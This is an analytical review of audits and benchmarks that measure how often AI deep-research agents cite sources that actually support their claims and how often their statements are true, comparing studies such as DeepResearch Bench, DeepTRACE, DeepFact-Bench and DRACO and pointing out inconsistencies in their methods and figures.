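Invented references have also turned up in published work. The *Lancet* audit could check 97.1 million of the 126 million references it scanned, and found 4,046 invented ones among them. CIDRAP reports that one in 277 papers had at least one in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit's precision was 91%, so about 9% of its flags were wrong, but this doesn't show how many fakes it missed. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined an October 2025 report on AI and customer experience by the consulting firm KPMG and found that only five of its 45 citations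 were accurate. Another 28 matched real sources but had altered titles or other details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells a tool for finding such errors, but The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the *Financial Times* verified its findings.

Neither case gives an error rate for research agents. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI tool but doesn't know which one, and some of the biomedical references may come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent research papers. People may also have edited the text before publication, removing some invented references or adding mistakes. The KPMG report also isn't a typical document, because GPTZero found it with an automated search for reports with hallucinated citations.

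## Evidence from audits of whether the cited page supports the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that answered a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a paper by its PubMed number. That number belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure is roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial. The citation would pass a link check, and a literature search would confirm the claim, so a checker would have to open the cited paper to notice the mistake.

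### From a report to a verdict

To audit citation support, a program extracts each claim-citation pair from a report and fetches the text of the cited page. A judge then reads the page and decides whether it supports the claim. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an early audit of this kind for commercial research agents. Its measure, FACT, uses a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to extract each claim with its cited link and judge whether the linked page supports the claim. If an agent states the same fact several times with the same link, the model keeps only one copy, so repetition doesn't affect the score.

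Some pages won't load, and a report's citation accuracy depends on how an audit counts them. Du and colleagues fetch pages with Jina Reader, a tool that turns a web address into plain text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use it too, and in their audit it returned an error for roughly 15% of addresses because the page was missing or behind a paywall. They left those sources out. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 15 of the pages don't load, and 60 of the other 85 support their claims. Citation accuracy is 71% if the 15 don't count and 60% if they count as failures. Leaving sources out can also lower a report's score, because a statement looks unsupported if the only page that backs it is behind a paywall.

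A yes-or-no verdict groups different outcomes together. Wu and colleagues give their judge five options: the page supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it, or doesn't provide enough material, or the claim has no citation. The judge is told to treat a nearby link as only a candidate, so it must first decide from the link's position whether the agent meant the link to cover the claim. The judge also gives a separate verdict on the claim itself and can use other sources to reach it. In the vaccine example, it could mark the citation as insufficient and the claim as supported. The scheme still uses the same label for a page that didn't load and a page about something else.

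*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines agents in which several sub-agents each write a short research note and a writer combines the notes into the report. Human annotators check the report's sentences against these notes instead of the cited pages. Each note has its own numbered references, so the number 3 can mean a different page in each, and the guidelines warn annotators not to mix them up. A language model writing the report could make the same mistake and attach the wrong citation to a true claim. Checking against the notes can catch errors the writer introduced, but not errors that were already in a note.

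None of these checks tests whether the cited page is reliable, so a blog post that repeats a study's claim counts as support just as the study itself does. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no benchmark yet covers every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

### Three measures from two grids

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues illustrate DeepTRACE's citation grid and support grid with an answer of seven statements and five listed sources. The answer contains these citations:

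| Statement | Cited source | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |

Citation accuracy is

citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations,

which is 4/7, or 57%.

The three bad citations would affect a reader differently. No listed source supports statement 3, so the reader would have to search elsewhere. Statement 6 is misattributed, but another listed source supports it, so a patient reader could find the right page.

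Citation thoroughness is

citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all statement-source pairs in which the source supports the statement.

The support grid has ten marks, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. For example, source 4 also supports statement 1, but the answer doesn't cite it there.

The share of unsupported statements is

relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements.

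One of the seven statements is filler. Of the other six, only statement 3 has no support, so the unsupported share is 1/6, or 17%. This measure ignores the citations, so a statement can count as supported even if its citation is wrong.

Thoroughness is the hardest of the three to interpret. Readers usually need only one good source, but if five sources support a statement and the agent cites one, it scores 20% for that statement. An agent could reach 100% by citing every source after every statement. You.com's ARI agent listed about 199 sources per answer and scored 97% for thoroughness, but its citation accuracy was 39%.

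### Commercial agents in 2025

The main audits differ in almost every part of their design:

| Audit | Date | Systems | Unit | Judge | Pages that don't load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Reports from April–May 2025 | 4 commercial agents, 12 search models | Statement and link, without duplicates | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No rule in the description of the method |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Results as of 27 August 2025 | 6 agents, 5 search tools | Sentence and each listed source | GPT-5 | Left out |
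| Haque and colleagues | Paper from 2026, on companies' 2025 quarters | 4 commercial agents | Claim and its links | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o searches the web for the source |
| Onweller and colleagues | Paper from 2026 | 14 models in one agent | Sentence and link, including earlier uncited sentences | Language model, not named | Fail the link check |
| Jeong | Paper from 2026 | Agents with ten biomedical search tools | Citation to a paper | Language model, with a second from another family | Identifiers that lead nowhere counted separately |

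Web search lets Haque and colleagues' audit assess citations that other audits would exclude or count as failures. But GPT-4o might find the same figure on a different page, and the claim would then pass even though the reader's link doesn't work.

Du and colleagues gave the systems 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Citation accuracy was 78.0% for OpenAI's agent, 81.4% for Google's, 83.6% for Grok's and 90.2% for Perplexity's. The search models ranged from 39% to 94%, with Anthropic's two models at the top and two of Perplexity's at the bottom. These figures are averages over tasks, and a task counts as zero if the system cited nothing.

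The researchers also report the average number of supported pairs per task, which they call effective citations. Google's agent averaged 111 and Grok's averaged 8. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) later refined the benchmark's prompts and added checklists, arguing that scores for the final report don't adequately reflect how well an agent searches and reasons.

FACT probably leaves out pages that don't load. Rao and colleagues checked the links in this benchmark's stored outputs and found that 18.5% of those from Google's agent were dead. FACT failed 18.6% of that agent's pairs. If FACT had counted dead links as failures, they would explain nearly all of that 18.6%, and almost every working page would have supported its claim. That is hard to believe, although some links may have died between the two studies. If FACT did leave out dead links, and they carried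 as many claims as live ones, counting them as failures would lower Google's accuracy to about 66% and OpenAI's to about 70%.

DeepTRACE's 303 questions include 168 on debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The researchers used scripts to collect answers from each product's public website. OpenAI's agent had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%, followed by You.com's standard agent at 72.3% and Microsoft's Copilot at 62.1%. The search tools' accuracy ranged from 31% to 68%.

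Three companies' agents appear in both audits. The number of citations per report isn't published for either, but one can estimate it from the figures that are:

| Agent | Accuracy, Du and colleagues | Accuracy, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations per report, Du and colleagues | Citations per report, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | about 52 | about 198 |
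| Google | 81.4% | 50.3% | about 137 | about 5 |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | about 35 | about 6 |

OpenAI's agent has the lowest accuracy of the three in the first audit and the highest in the second, while Perplexity's is more accurate than Google's in both. The products may have changed between the audits, and debate questions may be harder to source than research tasks. Another possible explanation, at least for Google, is that the scripts missed many citations or captured a much shorter kind of answer. Google's agent gave more than 100 citations per report in April, so it seems unlikely to have given only about five in August.

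### Numbers in DeepTRACE that don't fit together

DeepTRACE gives Google's accuracy as 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in its text. The table labels the result borderline, a category that starts at 50%, while the text labels it problematic, which means below 50%. The abstract gives a range of 40–80% for deep-research agents. The low end seems to come from the 40.3% figure, because the lowest figure for an agent in the first version's table is Google's 50.3%. The later version has the same discrepancy, and neither version shows which figure is right.

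Perplexity's results are harder to reconcile. Its agent wrote about 30 statements per answer and averaged 0.2 citations per statement, or about six per answer. At 58% citation accuracy, three or four of those should support their statements. But only 22.5% of the statements, about seven per answer, counted as relevant, and 97.5% of these were unsupported. That leaves about one supported relevant statement in every six answers.

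The two results could both be true if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to filler. That is unlikely, because the model was told in its prompt that cited sentences almost always contain substance. The accuracy figure might also cover only answers with citations, which would narrow the gap if many answers had none.

The source counts have a similar problem. Google's agent listed 33 sources per answer. If 14.5% of them were uncited, as reported, it would have cited about 28, but it gave only about five citations. The numbers would match if 14.5% were the share of sources it cited, and the formula printed in the paper does have cited sources in the numerator. But the same correction can't explain the result for You.com's ARI agent, which supposedly left none of its 199 sources uncited while giving about 66 citations.

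In three of the seven columns of the agents' table, the relevant share and the unsupported share add up to exactly 100%. OpenAI's agent, for example, has 87.5% relevant statements and 12.5% unsupported ones. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because relevance is a share of all statements and lack of support is a share of only the relevant ones. The 12.5% may be the share of irrelevant statements instead.

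These problems weaken the unsupported rates most. Citation accuracy doesn't depend on separating relevant statements from filler, so the range of roughly 40% to 80% for agents is still a useful rough result. The agents' ranking within that range is much less certain.

### Fourteen models in one research agent

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models instead of companies' finished products. They put each model into the same kind of research agent, with instructions on how to format citations and how much to search. Their 130 questions came from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions with short, checkable answers.

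The audit has three tests. A link passes the first if the page loads, so paywalled pages and blocked requests fail along with dead pages. The second and third tests then use a language model to check whether the page is about the same topic as the claim and, separately, whether it supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

| Model | Questions answered with citations | Page loads | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
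|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
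| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%, with an average of 55%. Broken links make up at most 6% of the total, so they can't explain scores this low. A reader who clicks a link will nearly always reach a page on roughly the right subject, and could easily take that as confirmation of the claim.

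Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Some of these differences may be noise, because each model seems to have answered fewer than 130 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate of 83.3% isn't possible with 130 questions, since 108 successes would give 83.1% and 109 would give 83.8%. All 14 success rates are possible with 30 questions or a multiple of 30. If each model answered 30, Pixtral Large's score comes from five reports.

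The support scores also exclude questions for which a model produced no citations, while FACT would count each of them as zero. Under FACT's rule, Claude Opus 4.5's score would drop from 77% to about 69%, and Pixtral Large's from 51% to about 9%.

The judge may also have read too little of each page to find the support. For the topic check, the researchers cut the page to its first 5,000 characters, about 800 words of English. They describe no cut for the support check, but their pseudocode passes the same stored page text to both checks, so the cut may have applied to both. That would produce the pattern in the table, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic but often doesn't contain the figure that a report cites. Rerunning the support check on full pages would show whether this happened.

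Onweller and colleagues conclude that citing more reduces accuracy, since OpenAI's models gave the most citations and Anthropic's had the best support scores. FACT's results for commercial agents don't show this pattern. Google's agent had nearly 14 times as many effective citations as Grok's, but its accuracy was only two points lower. Comparing companies can't isolate the effect of citation quantity, because their models differ in many other ways. Onweller and colleagues also varied the search depth for two models, and support fell as the agent searched more.

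### Why FACT's rates are so much higher

The four commercial agents in Du and colleagues' audit average 83% for citation accuracy, and the 11 models in Onweller and colleagues' comparison average 55%, even though some of the questions are the same. Agents probably didn't get that much worse between 2025 and 2026. The difference in method that best explains the gap is likely to be how the audits pair claims with citations.

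In FACT, a language model picks out the report's statements and their links. Onweller and colleagues' parser also pairs each link with the uncited sentences before it. Suppose 83% of links support the sentence they appear in, but only 27% support the earlier sentences that the parser adds. If the added pairs make up half the total, the overall score is 55%. These numbers are invented to match the averages, but they show that the pairing rule alone could produce the whole gap between those averages.

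*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that the position of a citation affects audit results. The study examined chat assistants with web search, looking for support for each claim first in the citation right after it and then in the answer's other citations. The citation right after the claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the setting. Other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial share of the rest. An audit that checks each claim only against the nearest link would fail those claims, even though the answer cites a page that supports them.

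The judges also have different instructions. FACT's judge decides whether the page provides sufficient evidence for the statement. Onweller and colleagues' judge checks the facts, numbers and dates, and gives a zero if any of them is contradicted, missing from the page or uncertain. A sentence with three correct details and one that the page doesn't mention might pass the first test but should fail the second.

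The studies also tested different systems. Du and colleagues tested products that companies had built for research, while Onweller and colleagues used their own agent, whose prompt may not have suited every model. The BrowseComp questions may also have led to a different kind of report. If the support check used shortened pages, that would have lowered the scores further.

Du and colleagues published the reports they evaluated, so someone could run Onweller and colleagues' parser and judge on them to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the systems. Until then, the two averages are best treated as measures of different things. FACT's 83% is closer to the chance that a page supports a statement that clearly belongs to its link, while the 55% is closer to the chance that a page supports a random sentence from the passage before the link.

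### Real papers that don't support the claim

The vaccine example comes from a benchmark of 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers haven't answered. Jeong chose unsolved questions because a model that has memorized an accepted answer may also have memorized the source usually cited for it, and can reproduce both without checking. The agents could query ten biomedical tools, including PubMed and a registry of clinical trials, for up to ten rounds.

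Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations did not lead to a source. Jeong contrasts this with a study of mathematical writing by language models, which invented almost 54% of their references. The tools may partly explain the difference, since an agent that searches PubMed receives real identifiers and doesn't have to make them up.

Of the citations that led to a paper, 15.9% (about 770) led to one that didn't support the claim. When a model from a different family judged them, the rate was 10.6% (about 510), a third lower. Both rates pool citations from all agents, so agents that cite more carry more weight. Weighting each agent equally could give quite different rates.

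Even the higher rate is much lower than the failure rates in Onweller and colleagues' audit, and close to FACT's rates for commercial agents. This may be because Jeong counts a citation once, however many sentences come before it.

Jeong hypothesizes that a citation to the wrong paper may do more harm than an invented one, because readers tend to trust a link that works, but doesn't test this. It is plausible for readers who only glance at the linked page. It seems less likely for the vaccine citation, because the cited paper's title alone would alert anyone who opened the link.

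In *BizSage* (2026), the developers of a business research agent took 20 literature surveys from each of several systems and looked up every reference in Crossref, a database of publications. The surveys by InternAgent-1.5 had only five invented references, but about 40% of the real ones came from unrelated fields. Checking that links work, however accurately, would not have caught these irrelevant references. The developers' own system had no invented references among 894, but they had an obvious interest in the comparison. Being on topic is also a much weaker requirement than supporting a claim.

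All the rates for finished commercial agents date from 2025. The 2026 papers cover newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Onweller and colleagues' comparison. But there seems to be no audit of citation support for the research agents companies have released since mid-2026.

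## Evidence from checking claims against the wider web and literature

Suppose an agent writes a report in December 2025 on TikTok's legal status in the United States and relies on articles from January 2024. Every link works and every article supports the sentence that cites it, so the report gets full marks for citation accuracy even though its information is nearly two years old. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Citation-Alignment Fallacy.

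Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested whether graders detect outdated information. For each of 20 questions on fast-changing topics, they produced one report with current information and two that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024. They then scored the reports with DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, in which a language model rates the text without searching the web. The average comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for those that stopped at January 2025. The researchers' own grader gave outdated reports lower scores because it first searches for the key facts on a topic and then turns each into a yes-or-no question about the report.

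Old or unreliable sources are one problem for a citation audit, and uncited claims are another. Let *s* be the share of a report's claims that have a supporting citation, *p* the share of those claims that are true, and *q* the share of the remaining claims that are true. Then

share of true claims = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

A citation audit helps to estimate *s* but gives no information about *p* or *q*. Suppose one report has supporting citations for 90% of its claims but takes them from poor websites, so that *p* is 80% and *q* is 50%. Another cites carelessly but draws on good sources, with *s* at 60%, *p* at 95% and *q* at 80%. The first report is 77% true and the second 89%, so an audit of citations would rank them the wrong way round. (The numbers are invented.)

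### Searching for evidence on each statement

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the share of true claims directly. They gave 100 research tasks to each of nine commercial systems and checked all 900 reports with their own agent, built on GPT-5-mini. A language model wrote the tasks for invented people in ten fields, such as finance, health and history. The researchers kept only tasks that seemed to need a web search.

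The checking agent works in four steps:

1. It splits the report into segments, which are easier to process than a long text and can be checked in parallel.
2. From each segment it extracts statements that involve something verifiable, such as a number, a date, an event, a place or a person.
3. For each statement it searches Google and collects evidence, whether or not the report gave a citation. It keeps the whole segment and the original task in view, which helps it work out what a phrase like "the regulator" refers to.
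4. It labels the statement right, wrong or unknown.

The second step probably misses some important claims. For example, the agent might never extract "The charge caused the fall in traffic" because it contains no number, date or name.

Here are the results, with the counts converted into shares of each system's statements:

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
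| Manus | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.5 | 72.4% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 69.5% | 9.2% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

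(Qwen's three counts add up to slightly less than its total, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

If every verdict is correct, the share of false statements is between the figure in the "wrong" column and the sum of the last two columns, which is 4% to 18% for Manus and 15% to 41% for Perplexity. These ranges are wide, and not all the verdicts are correct, since the agent agreed with human experts on only 73% of 80 statements. A gap of a few points between two systems therefore means little. The 11-point gap between Manus and Perplexity in the "wrong" column is harder to dismiss, although the agent could be worse at judging one system's reports than the other's.

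DeepSeek's reports averaged only 1.8 wrong statements, so Wang and colleagues credit it with avoiding false claims. But DeepSeek also made the fewest statements, and a larger share of them were wrong than for Google's or OpenAI's agent. The share matters more to someone copying a single figure from a report, and the count matters more to someone who has to correct the whole report.

The table doesn't show a trade-off between accuracy and the number of statements, though they suggest there may be one. Google's agent made the most statements and had the second-highest share correct, while Manus and Perplexity made similar numbers of statements but differed by 23 percentage points in the share correct.

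The checking agent may also have missed a larger share of the facts in long reports. OpenAI's reports averaged 41,300 characters and 46 extracted statements, or one for every 900 characters. Perplexity's averaged 13,700 characters and 61 statements, or one for every 220. Part of this gap may exist because OpenAI's agent writes more analysis and fewer facts, or because long web addresses add to the character count. But if the checking agent did miss more in long reports, its scores for OpenAI and Perplexity cover different proportions of the facts in their reports.

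### The 27% in DeepFact-Bench

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Bench, a benchmark of claims checked against the scientific literature. Experts labelled the claims, then revised the labels after reading evidence from AI checkers. The test set contains 621 claims from 15 reports, including 120 that the researchers made by inserting errors into real sentences to see whether the experts would notice. Of the other 501, 27.0% were unsupported, meaning that they were either contradicted or inconclusive.

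It also isn't an estimate of how much of a typical report is unsupported, because the researchers chose the 40 or so claims from each report for their importance and risk. They wanted the experts to spend their time on the errors that would do the most harm. If a report has 200 claims, and 27% of the 40 chosen claims and 5% of the other 160 are unsupported, the rate for the whole report is 9.4%. The 5% is a guess, because nobody checked the remaining claims in these reports.

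The 501 claims include 23 that the researchers picked because they were clearly true, again to test the experts. Without those, the rate rises to about 28%. The experts also chose to check the three out of six reports they felt most confident about, which may have been easier than the rest. With only 15 reports, one or two bad ones could move the average noticeably.

Still, readers rely more on a report's important claims than on its background sentences. For these 15 reports, 27% is probably closer to the risk in the important claims than an average over all sentences would be.

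The figure falls within the 18% to 41% range that Wang and colleagues found for wrong and unknown statements combined. The agreement doesn't confirm either result, because one study used specialist questions and checked selected claims, while the other used general questions and tried to check every statement its agent could extract.

### How far citation support and truth diverge

Four companies' agents appear in both Du and colleagues' citation audit and Wang and colleagues' fact-check:

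| Agent | Citations that support the claim | Statements right | Statements right, leaving out unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.9% | 80% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 61.8% | 84% |
| Google | 81.4% | 76.6% | 94% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 76.2% | 93% |

The two agents with the best citations have the lowest shares of correct statements, whether or not the unknowns are counted. Perplexity's agent may accurately cite unreliable pages, or most of its errors may be in uncited sentences. However, the audits used different tasks and collected reports about four months apart. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' citation audit, with results from August 2025, gave Perplexity only 58%. The comparison shows that one shouldn't read a citation score as a truth score, but four agents and two sets of questions are too few to establish that one score tends to fall as the other rises.

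Measuring the gap properly requires separate verdicts on the citation and the truth of the same claim. Wu and colleagues collect both in CompareDR, their benchmark for comparing research reports. When the model scoring a report finds a claim whose truth could change a score, it sends the quoted passage to a second model for checking. The second model judges the citation first and then, if necessary, searches for further evidence on the claim. Its instructions forbid it to change the citation verdict after that search, even if it finds another page that supports the claim.

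One example concerns the spinning cone column, a machine that removes alcohol from wine. Google's agent described it as working in two stages, at 26–32 and 35–45 degrees Celsius, and cited a study. The study was about GoLo, a different technology with different operating conditions, so it doesn't support the claim. The temperatures could still be right for a spinning cone column, and a checker would have to find a source about that machine to verify them. The scoring model lowered the report's evidence rating from 4 to 3 out of 5.

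Wu and colleagues don't report how often the two verdicts differed, and that rate would cover only claims that could change a score. The reports they examined come from much newer systems than those in the other audits, including an agent running GPT-6, but they publish no error rates for them. The evidence scores, which range from 40 to 86 out of 100, combine support for claims with source quality and comparisons between reports.

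The checks also made no difference to how well CompareDR predicted which of two reports a human reviewer preferred. It matched 69 of 80 preferences both with and without the check results. One reason may be that the reviewer, who saw none of these results, didn't notice the errors either. The checking model also made mistakes, such as using the wrong publication year. Sources it couldn't open sometimes led to lower scores, although it was instructed that failed access doesn't make a claim false.

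Jeong examined whether the biomedical agents gave more bad citations in answers that were poorly grounded in evidence, as one would expect if bad citations were a symptom of bad reasoning. Jeong found no detectable association, but notes that this doesn't prove the two are independent. Partial support complicates the comparison further. Of the citations that led to a real paper, 37.4% supported the whole claim and 46.7% supported only part of it. A reader who wants to verify a partly supported claim still has to look elsewhere for the rest.

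### Grading against a list of expected facts

Checking the claims in a report doesn't show which facts it leaves out. Ben Avraham and colleagues' grader can flag missing facts because an AI agent lists the key ones beforehand. Experts wrote the lists instead for *DRACO* (2026), a Perplexity benchmark of 100 tasks based on requests from the company's users.

For each task, one expert drafted a list of criteria with help from a language model, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert reviewed it. The final lists average 39.3 criteria, of which 20.5 concern factual accuracy. The rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and the citation of primary sources. A language model then decides whether the report meets each criterion. The criteria carry weights, with negative ones for harmful or false content, and the score is

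total weight of criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights,

limited to the range from 0% to 100%. Most penalties are modest, but dangerous medical advice can cost 500 points, enough to wipe out a report's score.

| System | Overall score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| Perplexity's agent (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8% | 57.9% |
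| Google's agent | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| OpenAI's agent (o3) | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI's agent (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 39.7% |

A report loses a point whether it gets an expected fact wrong or omits it, so a factual score of 67.9% doesn't mean that 32.1% of the agent's statements were false. A false statement that the experts didn't foresee usually doesn't lower the score. Only 0.4 of the 20.5 factual criteria per task are negative, so on many tasks a report could include every expected fact, add 20 false statements and still get full marks for accuracy.

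This makes DRACO a useful complement to Wang and colleagues' method. A short report with 25 true statements could score very well on their test and badly on DRACO. The reverse could happen with a long, comprehensive report that contains many errors, so neither score can be converted into the other.

The comparison between companies needs more caution. Perplexity's product came first, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* lists nine of the ten authors as affiliated with Perplexity. Some of the design worked against the company. The researchers sampled requests whose users had shown dissatisfaction, and they sent tasks back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90%. But they also rewrote the requests to add context and scope, partly because Perplexity's agent tended to succeed on requests that had them. The versions of OpenAI's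 agent dated from June 2025, while Perplexity's best result used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. With only search and code tools, that model scored slightly above Google's agent, so part of Perplexity's lead may come from the newer model.

Scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's leading agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The deep-research agents kept the same order under all three judges, but the paper's description of the order as stable does not hold for every system. Claude Opus 4.5 with tools scored five points below OpenAI's o3 agent under Gemini 3 Pro and nine points above it under Claude Sonnet 4.5.

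### When the checker finds the same mistake

A checker using open search can repeat the agent's error. In the earlier example, a newspaper transposed two digits and reported a 31% rise in bus journeys when the true figure was 13%. A checker that searches for "bus journeys rose by 31%" will probably find the same article and label the claim correct. Any websites that copied the article will look like independent confirmation.

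A checker following the instructions in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* would be open to this failure. It is allowed to accept a document's central figure if it finds at least one credible source that supports the figure. It must also look up whether the institution named as the source publishes such work, which would expose an invented institute but not a misprint in a real newspaper.

Ben Avraham and colleagues use neutral search queries, which should help because a search for "change in bus journeys after the charge" could bring up the bus company's figure as well as the newspaper's. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a claim counts as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts it, which is a reason for their checker to continue searching after the first match. Wang and colleagues' agent saves the evidence for each verdict, so they could count how often it relied on the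 page the report cited, but they don't publish that count.

A checker that finds both figures has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' three labels don't clearly cover a claim that some good sources support and others contradict. *MiroEval* (2026) extends their method with a fourth label, "conflict". The extra label is especially useful there because users can attach files to some of the tasks, and a company's spreadsheet may disagree with web reports about the company. (MiroEval comes from MiroMind, an AI company whose own system ranked first overall.) Labelling a claim as a conflict is more informative than calling it unknown, since more searching might resolve an unknown claim but may only find more sources on each side of a conflict. Readers still won't know from the label which source to believe, and a checker that stops at the first good source will never use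 it.

Facts also change after an agent writes its report. "The central bank's rate is 4%" may be true in August and false in November, and a checker that searches in November could mark it wrong. Wang and colleagues collected most of their reports between 19 August and 8 September 2025, but DeepSeek's on 10 November. If they checked all the reports at the same time, DeepSeek's had about two months less to go out of date, which may have raised its score slightly. Fixed lists of expected facts, such as DRACO's, also go out of date, so a report with the latest figure could eventually lose marks for not matching an old one.

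One remedy is to judge each claim on the evidence available when the agent wrote it, but this requires checking dates carefully. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks asked for research published before May 2024. A report used a study of 413 female caregivers in Hong Kong and gave its date only as 2024. The scoring model flagged the missing month, but someone had to look up the journal's record to find that the study was published on 27 September, nearly five months after the cutoff.

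## Controlled experiments on what makes reports less accurate

Audits compare products that differ in many ways at once, so they reveal little about what causes the errors. To find causes, some researchers have changed one condition at a time, such as how much an agent may search. Others have traced errors back through the system that produced them.

### Searching more

After comparing 14 models, Onweller and colleagues ran a further experiment on two of them. They capped the number of tool calls (searches, for example) that the agent could make for each report, and raised the cap in steps from 2 to 150. The table shows how often the cited page supported the claim:

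| Cap on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every cap, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude, which are relative drops of 79% and 28%. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points.

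Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. A model that combines facts from many pages has more chances to mix them up or credit the wrong page. This is plausible, but raising the cap probably changed the reports in other ways. An agent limited to two calls sees few sources and may write a short report of general statements. With 150 calls, it can include specific figures, which are harder to get right.

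The rule for attaching citations could also have contributed. Under backward attribution, a link also covers the uncited sentences before it, so longer passages between links create more pairs that are likely to fail. If deeper searches led to longer passages between links, support would fall even if the model handled each source equally well. A direct test of overload would give the model the same useful pages every time, vary the number of irrelevant ones, and fix the length of the report.

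The scores at the lowest cap may also rest on very few citations. The paper gives no counts for each cap, but 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and 4 out of 5 is 80.0%. Larger counts would fit too. If Claude's score really came from five pairs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 96%, and the drop to 57.9% could be chance. GPT-5.4's drop is harder to explain this way, since even 11 out of 14 gives an interval that starts at about 52%, far above 16.7%. (Both intervals assume that pairs pass or fail independently, which is generous when several come from one report.)

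The experiment's scores also don't match the 14-model comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in that comparison, where the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. In the experiment, it scored between 17% and 37% with caps of 70 to 150 calls. Something other than search depth, perhaps the choice of questions, must have changed its score by at least 10 points.

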